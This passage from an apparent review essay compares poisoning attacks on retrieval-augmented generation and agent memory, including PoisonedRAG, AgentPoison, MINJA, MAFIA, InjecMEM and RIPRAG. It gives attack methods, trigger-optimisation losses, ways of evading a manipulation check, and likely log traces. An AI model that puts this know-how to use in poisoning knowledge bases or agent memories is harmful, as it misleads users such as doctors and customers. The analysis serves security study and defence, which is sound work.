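| CorruptRAG, from Zhang and colleagues | 1 / 5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
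| AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* | 1 / 5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 1 / 5 | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |
| *InceptionRAG* | 2 / 10 | GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4 Fast | 80–88% | 85–90% | 81–83% |

This table is not a reliable way to rank the attacks, because results for PoisonedRAG, a baseline in all four papers, differ from one paper to the next. Zhang and colleagues and *One Shot Dominance* both tested it with one passage, the Contriever retriever, five retrieved texts and GPT-4o. On MS-MARCO, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 61%, while *One Shot Dominance* measured 25%. The target questions may explain part of that difference, since *One Shot Dominance* reused Zou and colleagues' questions and Zhang and colleagues drew their own at random.

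The corpora differ much more. *One Shot Dominance* used the original knowledge bases, which contain millions of texts. *ToxicRAG* indexed only the genuine passages linked to its 100 target questions, which was 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA. It added one planted document per question, so poison made up about 45% of the Natural Questions corpus and a third of the HotpotQA corpus. By comparison, the poison for a single target question in Zou and colleagues' attack made up fewer than two texts in a million.

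With so few genuine passages, a question from Natural Questions had little more than one correct passage to retrieve. The rest of the top five were passages about other questions, and many of those were also planted. ToxicRAG's success rate was lowest on MS-MARCO, which had a larger corpus of 9,139 genuine passages. *ToxicRAG* states that its main results do not describe retrieval over the full datasets.

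The papers also measure success differently. *One Shot Dominance* counts any response that contains the false answer as a success. *ToxicRAG* uses a DeepSeek model to judge whether the response adopts the false answer, and excludes cases where the clean system had already given that answer. Dahal and Xiong argue for comparing each question's clean and poisoned responses in this way, because the success rate alone doesn't show whether the poison caused the answer. However, the DeepSeek model that judges the responses in *ToxicRAG* also wrote the poisoned documents.

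*ToxicRAG* reran the older attacks under its own conditions. CorruptRAG's template, which had reached 84% to 98% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, fell to between 28% and 58%. CorruptRAG's rewritten version reached 55% to 77%, and AuthChain 53% to 83%. These are the only reruns of CorruptRAG and AuthChain among the four papers, and they come from a competitor. *ToxicRAG* also used much smaller models than Zhang and colleagues did, so the drop doesn't show that the original figures were wrong.

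ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival was between 0 and 11 percentage points, but its own results differed by 17 points under the same nominal settings. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, it scored 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. Each figure comes from a single run, and *ToxicRAG* does not guarantee that different attacks were tested on the same questions. It makes no claim of statistical significance.

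Peer review offers some reassurance about the two older attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) lists CorruptRAG in the proceedings of an ACM conference on access control and AuthChain in the findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. InceptionRAG is on the programme of ACM's computer security conference in November 2026. But the success rates for ToxicRAG and InceptionRAG come only from the papers that introduced them.

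A broader benchmark, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), evaluated 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard datasets and significantly worse on the expanded ones. This benchmark is not fully independent either, because four of the researchers also worked on CorruptRAG. However, they had no obvious interest in finding that poisoning attacks weaken on other data, which makes that result more persuasive than another success for their own method would be.

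### How much depends on knowing the question?

In all four attacks, the attacker knows the question in advance. That advantage remains even when the attacker is limited to one passage, so the number of passages and the knowledge of future queries have to be considered separately. Someone poisoning a returns policy can guess fairly well what customers will ask, while someone poisoning an engineering wiki may know only the general subject.

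Attacks lose little effectiveness when the attacker knows what a question means but not its exact words. When questions were rephrased, AuthChain's success rate changed by between -6 and +5 points, depending on the model and dataset. The success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions. On MS-MARCO, the two versions of CorruptRAG still reached 74% and 79%. *InceptionRAG* tested retrieval with five rewordings of each question, and the system retrieved both planted passages 99.9% of the time.

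Poisoning is harder when the attacker knows only the topic of the questions. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) therefore measures retrieval separately for the questions used to build the poison and for new questions on the same topic, in knowledge bases of up to a million documents. Some attacks try to cover many questions with a small set of shared texts. Tran and colleagues describe one, UniC-RAG, which groups sample questions by similarity and optimises texts for each group. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters, and how many questions the attack covers depends on how well the samples represent what people will ask.

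Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the question in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. They studied programming assistants that retrieve example code before writing a new function. The knowledge base held about 12,000 secure functions in C, C++, Java and Python, and the attacker added real functions with known security flaws. In one scenario, the attacker knew the programmer's request and added the flawed functions closest to it. In the other, the attacker didn't know the request, so they grouped the existing code by similarity and added flawed counterparts for the most typical functions in each group.

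The main comparison used JINA, an embedding-based retriever, which returned one example per request. When the attacker knew the request and added seven flawed functions, the retrieved example was flawed 42% of the time. An attacker who didn't know the requests had to add a flawed function for every entry in the knowledge base to reach the same rate. Lin and colleagues judged 26% of the code GPT-4o generated to be vulnerable with a clean knowledge base, and 47% in both poisoned cases.

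Even a single flawed function produced a retrieval rate of 38% and raised GPT-4o's share of vulnerable code to 42%. The seven functions target one known request, while the full set covers every request, so comparing them needs care. An attacker who doesn't mind which programmers are affected can have some effect without the full set. Adding flawed functions for a fifth of the entries raised the share of vulnerable code written by CodeLlama, Meta's programming model, from 29% to 36%.

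Changing the retriever nearly eliminated the benefit of knowing the request. With BM25, which matches keywords, seven flawed functions gave a retrieval rate of 7%, compared with 43% when the attacker added one for every entry. The attacker had chosen the seven using an OpenAI embedding model, so they suited JINA, which also compares embeddings, but were much less likely to share the exact terms that BM25 matches. PoisonedRAG avoids this problem by copying the question into the passage, whereas Lin and colleagues' attacker inserted existing code. Knowing a question therefore helps most when the attacker can also write a text that different retrievers will match to it.

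A language model judged whether the generated code was vulnerable, and manual checks put its accuracy at 77% to 81%. The increase from one flawed function is large enough to take seriously, but differences of one or two points between settings are too small.

### What makes the attacks fail?

Retrieving more text helps only if the extra text contains useful evidence. Zou and colleagues' attack weakened slowly as the number of retrieved texts rose above five. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same as the number rose from 5 to 30. Zhang and colleagues found few correct texts among the top five, so many of the additional texts probably didn't answer the question and therefore didn't contradict the planted passage. *ToxicRAG* tested up to 100 texts and found that attacks responded differently, possibly in part because very long inputs were cut off.

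Adding texts known to be correct had a clearer effect. On Natural Questions, it reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 80%, or from 95% to 81% in its rewritten form. An operator with several sources confirming the 30-day policy is therefore well protected against a plain false statement, but much less so against a passage that calls those sources outdated.

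Conversation can also supply correct evidence. *One Shot Dominance* tested AuthChain on GPT-3.5 with three rounds of relevant dialogue before the target question. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The suggested explanation is that the dialogue supported the right answer. Most attack papers test isolated questions, so they would miss this effect.

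The way a system prepares and ranks documents may matter even more. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) tested existing attacks with realistic chunking and reranking and reports severe drops in performance, with chunk size and the choice of reranker both having a strong influence. Like *Confundo*, which raises the same objection about chunking, it then presents a new attack that copes better with these conditions. Each paper's new attack looks better if older ones look weak, but the results also mean that chunking and reranking won't reliably stop an attacker who plans for them.

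*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) examines the same problem for prompt injections. Its experiments start with an altered document in tenth place and compare three arrangements: the model reads all ten texts, reads all ten after a reranker reorders them, or reads only the reranker's top five. In the third, the model sees the altered document only if reranking moves it up at least five places. Earlier work had skipped the reranker, so it measured how persuasive an injected text was but not whether the text would reach the model.

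Combining keyword search with embedding search can help against attacks designed for embeddings alone. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests an attack that works only if the system retrieves two particular documents together. Pure embedding search returned both in 38% of cases, while the three settings that combined it with keyword search never did. A passage that copies the user's question would be a harder test, because it also matches on keywords.

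Fang and colleagues found that more elaborate systems, including those that retrieve conditionally or in loops, hold conversations, or act as agents, are all still susceptible, although Zou and colleagues' search agent had resisted attacks better than their standard system.

### Results on newer models

Whether stronger models resist poisoning better seems to depend on what the poison requires them to do. They seem somewhat better at resisting PoisonedRAG's plain false claims. In *DenialRAG*'s tests, a single planted passage worked less often on frontier models than on cheaper ones. Of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o was also the most resistant in five of six comparisons, although CorruptRAG still succeeded on at least 84% of questions.

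AuthChain does not show the same pattern. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, was the least vulnerable of the six on both MS-MARCO and Natural Questions, at 74% on each, compared with 84% and 81% for GPT-4o. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o, at 90% compared with 88%. A model that follows linked evidence more reliably may also follow a false chain more reliably, but these differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that.

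*InceptionRAG* goes further and argues that better reasoning makes models more vulnerable to its attack. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B. This makes sense because the attack requires the model to combine two statements, and a model that can't connect them won't reach the false conclusion. But the two models also differ in age, training and how closely they follow instructions. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes from the same family, with the suffixes removed.

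*Semantic Chameleon* tested 15 attack scenarios on five models, three of them from 2025 or 2026. In each scenario, one planted document carries the harmful content and another activates it. The first document alone had no effect on any of the models. With both, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.3, 60% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Meta's Llama 4. It succeeded about as often on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, as on GPT-5.3.

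With 15 scenarios per model, GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by two successes, 7 compared with 9. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 15 is roughly 25% to 70%. Llama 4's result stands out more, but one model is weak evidence for *Semantic Chameleon*'s broader conclusion that open-weight models are dramatically more susceptible.

Even the ranking of the models depends on what counts as harm. Claude had a higher attack success rate than GPT-5.3, but only 6.7% of its scenarios ended in a safety violation, compared with between 33% and 87% for GPT-5.3 and the two GPT-4o models.

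## What does write access add over sending queries?

Someone who can only send queries cannot poison an ordinary RAG chatbot for other users, but they may be able to poison an agent with memory. An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a database or ordering a product. Many agents store each finished task as a record of the request and the steps that followed. When a similar request arrives, the agent retrieves a few of these records and uses them as worked examples. If all users share one memory, one person's request can guide the agent's work for someone else.

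An attacker with write access can put a malicious record directly into the agent's memory, while a query-only attacker has to get the agent to write it.

### Inserting records that a trigger retrieves

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) introduced AgentPoison, an attack for someone who can insert a few records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record contains an ordinary request with a trigger added, paired with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. The attacker wants the agent to take that action whenever a request contains the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

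The attack depends on finding a trigger that moves any request containing it into a part of the embedding space that ordinary requests don't occupy. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they lie there too, and the retriever finds them first. Chen, Xiang and colleagues search for such a trigger by minimising two quantities, called losses. The uniqueness loss measures how far triggered requests lie from ordinary ones:

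$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}(x) = -\frac{1}{N\,|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - c_n \rVert$$

Here $x$ is the trigger, $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of sample requests, $q \oplus x$ is a request with the trigger inserted, and $E$ is the embedding model. The points $c_1, \dots, c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form. The minus sign makes the loss smaller as the average distance grows.

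The compactness loss measures how far triggered requests lie from one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \lVert E(q \oplus x) - \bar{E}(x) \rVert$$

where $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the triggered requests.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and ordinary requests clustered around (0, 0) and (6, 0). If a trigger moves two sample requests to (3, 4), both are 5 units from each centre, so the uniqueness loss is −5 and the compactness loss is 0. If another trigger moves one request to (3, 4) and the other to (3, −4), the uniqueness loss is still −5, but each request is 4 units from their average, (3, 0), so the compactness loss is 4. A single planted record could then be close to either request, but not to both.

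The attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}_{uni} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{cpt}$, where $\lambda$ weights the compactness loss relative to the uniqueness loss. The trigger must also make the harmful action likely and read naturally within the request. The attacker searches for the trigger by swapping tokens, much as HotFlip does. On the driving agent, removing the uniqueness loss reduced retrieval success from 80% to 57%, and removing the compactness loss reduced it to 63%.

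### Which AgentPoison success rate to use

Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested three agents, using GPT-3.5 and versions of Meta's LLaMA3. They planted 20 records among about 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 in EHRAgent, which answers questions about electronic health records. Their abstract gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which is correct for the first two agents, but the rate for EHRAgent is nearly 0.3%.

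AgentPoison's abstract also gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval result. In 81.2% of tests (82% in the introduction), every retrieved record was a planted one. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the harmful action 59.4% of the time. The intended harm, such as a collision, followed in 62.6% of all tests (63% in the introduction). This last figure is the closer equivalent to PoisonedRAG's attack success rate, which counts final answers.

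Even the 63% may include harm that the attack didn't cause. In one test of EHRAgent with LLaMA3, retrieval succeeded 96.7% of the time, but the agent chose the target action in only 7.7% of those cases. So the target action occurred in at most about 11% of all cases, yet the end-to-end success rate was 68.9%. Without an attack, this agent was correct only 32.8% of the time, so ordinary errors probably account for some of the difference.

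AgentPoison needs very few planted records. With just one, retrieval still succeeded 62% of the time on average. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of only 0.74%.

Getting the trigger into the victim's request is harder, and Chen, Xiang and colleagues assume that this happens. An ordinary user has no reason to type an optimised phrase, so the attacker would need another route, such as a compromised plugin that alters requests. Small changes to the trigger can also weaken the attack. Adding three random letters reduced retrieval success on the driving agent from 80% to 47%.

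The attacker also needs white-box access to an embedding model, though not necessarily the one the agent uses. Triggers built for one model often worked on others, including an OpenAI model available only through an API.

### Getting the agent to write the record

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that attackers often have direct access to an agent's memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who cannot directly edit the memory or alter other users' requests. The attack requires that users share a memory or that the attacker take over an account that writes to the victim's memory.

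The attacker picks a term that the victim will use anyway, such as a patient's identification number, instead of adding a trigger. The attacker aims to make the agent handle requests about patient A as if they concerned patient B. A doctor who asks for A's prescriptions would receive B's.

An agent asked about patient A would not normally reason about patient B. MINJA therefore uses *bridging steps*, which are short pieces of reasoning that give the agent an apparent reason to go from one patient to the other. The attacker cannot write these steps into memory directly, so they add a hint to an otherwise normal request, and the agent generates the steps itself. It then continues with B's data and stores the request and the reasoning together.

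The stored request still contains the hint, which makes it less similar to what a doctor would ask. *Progressive shortening* removes this difference. The attacker repeats the request with a little less of the hint each time, and the agent retrieves its own earlier records as examples. These records make up for the missing words, so the agent keeps producing the same reasoning. By the last round the hint has gone, and the agent stores

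$$(a_v, \; [\,b_{v,t},\; R_{a_t}\,])$$

where $a_v$ is an ordinary-looking request about the victim term $v$, $b_{v,t}$ is the bridge from $v$ to the target term $t$, and $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that would be correct for a request about $t$. A later request about $v$ resembles $a_v$, so the agent retrieves the record and follows its example.

### High success rates from nearly empty memories

Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the intended bad reasoning (injection success), and 76.8% of victims' later requests did the same (attack success). Average attack success ranged from 57% for EHRAgent on MIMIC-III, a hospital dataset, to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o.

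When the tests began, EHRAgent's memory held only four genuine records and the other two agents' memories were empty. For each pair of terms, Dong and colleagues usually mixed 15 attack queries with 50 ordinary requests that did not mention the victim term. Even if each attack query counts only once, that makes more than a fifth of EHRAgent's memory poisoned, compared with less than 0.3% in AgentPoison's test of the same agent. Shortening took four or five rounds, so the attacker sent 75 to 90 queries per pair if every attack query went through every round.

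Adding more ordinary requests weakened the attack on one of the datasets. Using three pairs of terms for each, Dong and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Ordinary requests | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Shopping agent | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

They suggest that requests in MIMIC-III are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so a genuine record about another patient can outrank a poisoned one about the victim. In eICU, a second hospital dataset, the attack replaced one medication with another, and the system kept retrieving the poisoned records.

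### When genuine records get in the way

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested MINJA on an agent that already had six genuine records, two of them about the victim. The attack success rate fell from 62% with an empty memory to 6.67% with those six records for GPT-4o-mini, and from 52.94% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. A hospital's agent would soon have more than 100 records, some of them about the victim.

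The two models resisted in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, injection success fell from 100% to about 27%, so most of the bad reasoning never appeared. With Llama, nearly all injections succeeded, but the model did not follow them when the victim's request arrived. A high injection rate can therefore occur without any successful attacks.

Retrieving more records helped the attacker. Attack success rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent four queries instead of two. Doubling the queries alone had made no significant difference. Longer lists weakened PoisonedRAG, but here the genuine records ranked above the poisoned ones, so a longer list was more likely to include poisoned records.

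Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and a weak attacker. The attacker sent two queries before the victim's request, and the stored records still contained part of the hint. The agent also compared requests by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so leftover words pushed a record further from a clean request. The results show that MINJA can fail against a handful of relevant records, but not how a more persistent attacker would do.

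Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MAFIA*, gave the attacker more queries and made the memory far larger. It held about 5,800 genuine records for the two hospital datasets and 2,000 for each of two other tasks. The attacker could send 90 attack queries per pair on MIMIC-III and 30 on the other datasets. A separate model also checked incoming requests for signs of manipulation before the agent could store them. These are the attack success rates for MINJA and for their own attack, MAFIA, without and with that check:

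| Dataset | MINJA: no check / check | MAFIA: no check / check |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60.1% / 8.4% | 75.2% / 75.2% |
| eICU | 66.3% / 0% | 92.6% / 90.7% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 8.9% / 0% | 58.5% / 56.7% |
| Hugging Face Hub (choosing software models) | 29.6% / 14.8% | 63.7% / 63.0% |

On MIMIC-III, nearly 6,000 genuine records weakened MINJA less than six did in the tests by Sunil and colleagues. The attacker's 90 queries on MIMIC-III all concerned the same patient, so poisoned records could outnumber the genuine ones nearby. In the tests by Sunil and colleagues, there were two attack queries and two genuine records about the victim. The method of comparison probably mattered too, since Chen, Gao and colleagues used embeddings and found that Levenshtein matching hinders both attacks. As with document corpora, the total size of the memory is a poor predictor of whether an attack will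 work, which depends on how many genuine records are close to the victim's request.

MAFIA changes where the poisoned records go and how the attacker phrases them. The attacker first sends harmless-looking requests that get the agent to reveal questions it has stored from other users. The attacker then groups these questions by similarity to see what people tend to ask, and spreads the attack queries across the groups. The smallest groups come first, because fewer genuine records compete there and the early successes can serve as examples for later injections. The attacker also replaces MINJA's instruction-like hint with a short note that presents the substitution as a fact about the data. The check flagged at most 7.4% of these records, compared with 68% to 83% of MINJA's.

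This probing works only if the agent discloses other people's questions, which is itself a security failure. But the probing accounts for only part of MAFIA's success. For one pair of patients, removing both the probing and the selection that relies on it lowered the attack success rate from 73.8% to 58.3%. Keeping a system's records private would therefore weaken the attack but not stop it.

### One message, or none

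MINJA and MAFIA require dozens of queries. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a single message, which has to affect later questions on a whole topic, such as health. The attacker cannot see the memory but has white-box access to the language model, an assumption that MINJA does not make.

The message has two parts. A long *anchor* contains many words that are typical of the topic, so that the system retrieves the message for later questions about it. A short *command*, which the attacker finds by computer search, makes the model produce a chosen output. After retrieval, the system combines the message with other memories in an order that the attacker cannot predict. Tian and colleagues therefore look for a command $c$ that works in many positions and contexts, by minimising

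$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\big[-\log P_\theta(y^\star \mid C_{i,p}(c))\big]$$

Here $C_{i,p}(c)$ is the $i$-th sample prompt with the command inserted at position $p$, $y^\star$ is the output the attacker wants, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to it. A command optimised for a single fixed prompt never worked in their tests.

Tian and colleagues also explain why AgentPoison is poorly suited to this kind of system. Its trigger relies on a stable arrangement of embeddings, but an agent's memory changes with every conversation. MemoryOS, the main system they tested, also uses keywords and summaries to find records, so occupying an empty region of the embedding space is not enough.

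With a small Qwen model, MemoryOS retrieved the poisoned message for 46.5% of questions on the topic. When it did, the model gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time, for an end-to-end success rate of 35.6%. The end-to-end rate on MemGPT, another memory system, was 18.1%.

The retrieval figure is an average over three periods, and the rate falls as users ask more questions. The system retrieved the message for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, but for 35.4% over the first 50. The command also works on few models. A command built for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had no effect on the 3-billion or 14-billion versions. Building it for two sizes at once raised the success rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%.

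An attacker may not even need to use the agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one piece of text that the agent reads while working for its user, such as an email. The text might falsely say that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the agent saves this preference, it may apply it to invoices long after the email has left its context. The attack requires neither a memory shared between users nor an account on the system.

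Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of tasks using GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks with plain poisoned text, and in 9.3% to 46.3% after another model had repeatedly revised the text to suit each memory system. In longer sequences that mixed several kinds of task and followed about 50 harmless conversations, the range was 0% to 5.3%.

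A low rate per task can still affect many users. Memora, one of the five systems, had the 5.3% rate, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of those longer sequences. The poison can also multiply, because an agent that follows a poisoned record may store what it did as a new record. Deleting the original does not necessarily end the attack.

This attacker depends on how an agent stores information. Four of the systems kept some form of the plain poisoned text in nearly every case. Mem0, which has a language model extract facts before storing anything, did so 61% of the time. Graphiti almost always stored the text, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, and in one case that Yang and colleagues examined, those statements didn't include the poison.

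### Combining writing with queries

Some attackers can both write to a knowledge base and influence queries. Two such attacks show what each ability adds more clearly than comparing AgentPoison with MINJA would, because each attack changes one ability while keeping the other.

In RIPRAG, by Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RIPRAG*, the attacker adds documents to a RAG system's knowledge base, asks the target question and sees whether the false answer appears. The attacker needs to know nothing about the retriever, reranker or model. A small language model writes the documents and learns from a reward for each one:

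$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\, r_{suc} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{sim}$$

The first term, $r_{suc}$, is 1 if the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. Early attempts usually fail, which would leave the model with nothing to learn from, so $r_{sim}$ partly rewards a document that shares words with the question and contains the false answer. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

PoisonedRAG's attacker receives no such feedback. In Lv and colleagues' tests of a system with two embedding models and a reranker, a single PoisonedRAG document succeeded on only 23% to 39% of Natural Questions targets. They report that RIPRAG improved on their PoisonedRAG baselines by up to 72 percentage points across all their tests. Feedback therefore seems most useful when the attacker can add few documents to a system they don't understand, but it makes the attack more conspicuous because the attacker must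 keep adding documents and repeating the question. The attacker cannot delete anything in this set-up, so failed attempts would remain in the knowledge base.

*PIDP-Attack* starts with control over other users' queries and adds write access to the knowledge base. The attacker appends a question of their choosing to each query and plants passages that answer it falsely. The retriever then finds those passages whatever the user originally asked. This solves a problem that AgentPoison leaves open, which is how to get the trigger into a user's query.

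Altering queries alone succeeded 45.8% of the time on average, compared with 98.1% when passages were also planted. When the model received only genuine texts, it often did not follow the inserted instruction. The full attack needs about as many planted passages as the system retrieves, but the attacker doesn't need to know in advance what users will ask. The success rate measures only whether the false answer appears, and a user who asks about delivery times and receives an answer about something else may well notice.

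### What writing buys, and what it costs

An attacker with write access can choose the entire record, so AgentPoison can pair any request with any action. MINJA and MAFIA can store only what the agent itself will produce, so they are limited to plausible substitutions, such as one patient for another.

Write access also lets an attacker bypass the system's own process for creating records. A query-only attack can fail during that process if the agent ignores the hint, a check blocks the query or a summary omits the important part. Inserting a record directly avoids these problems unless the operator also checks direct writes. For either attack to work, the record must still rank high enough to be retrieved, and the model must follow it.

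The attacker must first get write access, through credentials, a compromised service or a source that the operator ingests. A directly inserted memory record may also be easier to identify afterwards. Genuine records come from conversations, so an operator who compared the two would notice a record without a matching conversation. MINJA's records have matching conversations, but these can be traced to the account that the attacker used.

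An attacker with write access doesn't need a trigger. AgentPoison uses one to keep the attack hidden until the attacker wants it, but the attacker could instead plant a record about a particular patient, as MINJA does, and wait for an ordinary request. If the attacker can also use the agent, they can do everything a query-only attacker can. MINJA's higher average success rate, 76.8% compared with AgentPoison's 62.6%, therefore doesn't mean that sending queries is the more powerful method.

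The two averages come from different models, memories and definitions of success. Both attacks were tested on EHRAgent, but AgentPoison had 2 poisoned records among about 700, while MINJA had at least 15 among several dozen. The other figures are just as hard to compare because Yang and colleagues count all later tasks, including those where the poison never appeared, while Tian and colleagues ask only about the target topic.

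Comparing what each attacker needs is more reliable. The papers contain little information about logs, so the final column lists the traces each attack's steps would leave if the operator recorded them.

| Attack | What the attacker can do | What the attacker must know | Likely traces in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Insert a few records; have a trigger appear in victims' requests | Parameters of the agent's embedding model or a similar one | Records with no matching conversation; the same odd phrase in several requests |
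| MINJA | Send queries to an agent with shared memory | A term that victims will use | Many near-identical queries from one account, with a hint that gets shorter |
| MAFIA | The same, with up to 90 attack queries per pair | The same, plus the general structure of the data | About 300 probing queries, then the attack queries |
| InjecMEM | Send one message, or have a compromised tool deliver it | The target topic and the language model's parameters | One long message with a strange string of text |
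| *MemoryDojo* | Control one text that the agent reads | What the agent is likely to read; for the revised version, which memory system it uses | The poisoned text in a tool's output; no account belonging to the attacker |
| RIPRAG | Add documents and send queries | The target question and whether each attempt worked | Repeated uploads, each followed by the same question |
| PIDP | Add a few passages and alter other users' queries | Nothing about what users will ask | New passages on one question; the same added text in many users' queries |

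## What can be done with access to the index or the retriever?

Most of the attacks described so far add text and rely on the retriever to rank it above the genuine material. A knowledge-base administrator, a database host or the supplier of an embedding model can also delete the genuine page, change its labels, alter the vector the system uses to find it, or supply a retriever that finds something else.

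### Deleting or editing the correct documents

In the returns example, one planted passage reaches the top five alongside the page that gives 30 days. If the attacker deletes that page, the sixth-ranked text moves up. Planted text still makes up only a fifth of what the model reads, but nothing there contradicts it any more. The share of planted text tracked success closely in Zou and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't capture this change.

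Evidence on how much deletion helps an attacker is indirect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding correct texts sharply weakened a single PoisonedRAG passage. Removing correct texts should strengthen it, though perhaps by less, because the system often retrieves few of them anyway. Deletion also reduces the need for elaborate wording. A CorruptRAG passage has to describe the correct answer as outdated because the model may also read that answer, but an attacker who has removed it can plant a plain false statement.

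An attacker who edits an existing page doesn't need to add a document, so an operator who watches only for new documents would miss the change. Changing "30" to "10" should barely move the page's embedding, so the page should keep its rank. It also keeps its address and its standing as the official source.

An attacker who wants to falsify a policy has to find every copy of it. In *One Shot Dominance*, plain forgeries almost never worked when three quarters of the documents were correct, so a policy that appears on one page is probably much easier to falsify than one repeated in the customer FAQ and the staff handbook.

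Xu and colleagues list one attack, The Silent Saboteur, that edits relevant documents instead of adding new ones. In a demonstration, the security company UpGuard (2025) uploaded misleading documents to a vector database, removed correct ones, and replaced others with texts that sent users to an attacker's resources. The demonstration confirms that these operations are possible but gives no success rates. PoisonedRAG and the attacks modelled on it also report no success rate for deletion, because their attackers can only add text.

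### Changing the metadata

An index stores metadata beside each embedding, such as a date, a source, a department or the customer the record belongs to. Many systems filter or rank by these fields. Without changing any text, someone who can write to them could make an old draft look like the newest policy, or give the genuine page an expired date so that a filter drops it.

False source labels could be especially useful against defences that trust labels. The defence in *TriShieldRAG* re-ranks retrieved documents partly by provenance tags, and it works only if those tags are accurate. A false label might also influence the model directly if the system shows it to the model. The invented endorsements in *One Shot Dominance* had a strong effect, but they were in the text, so the result may not carry over to a metadata field.

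Permissions can also depend on stored labels. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), vector databases separate customers' data using methods including namespaces, partition keys and ordinary SQL database permissions. If a stored key determines who can retrieve a record, an attacker who changes the key could put a poisoned document into another customer's results or hide a correct one from the people who need it.

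These effects follow from how such systems work. None of the studies named here measured how often changing only the metadata produces a false answer.

### Separating the embedding from the text

A PoisonedRAG passage has to resemble the question to be retrieved, and it also has to state the false claim. An attacker who can write embeddings directly can store text that states the false claim with a vector that matches the question. Retrieval then depends only on the vector, so the text can be anything.

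Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and a length of 1, so that cosine similarity is the dot product. A customer's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The returns page has (0.8, 0.6), which gives

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

A notice saying that the wiki has no information on this subject has the embedding (1, 0) and a similarity of 0.6 to the question, so the retriever would rank it far below the returns page. If the attacker stores the notice with the vector (0.6, 0.8), its similarity becomes 1 and it ranks first, although its text hasn't changed. The attacker can also store (0.8, −0.6) for the returns page. The page's text stays in the database unchanged, but its similarity falls to 0, so the retriever no longer finds it for this question.

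Someone reviewing the documents would not notice that the embeddings don't match them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this problem in "knowledge packs", which are signed updates for devices that work offline. Computing embeddings is slow on a small device (950 passages took a Raspberry Pi 5 about 29 minutes in their earlier work), so packs usually include precomputed embeddings. The signature proves who published the pack, but not that the embeddings match the texts. Both researchers work for a company that sells software in this area.

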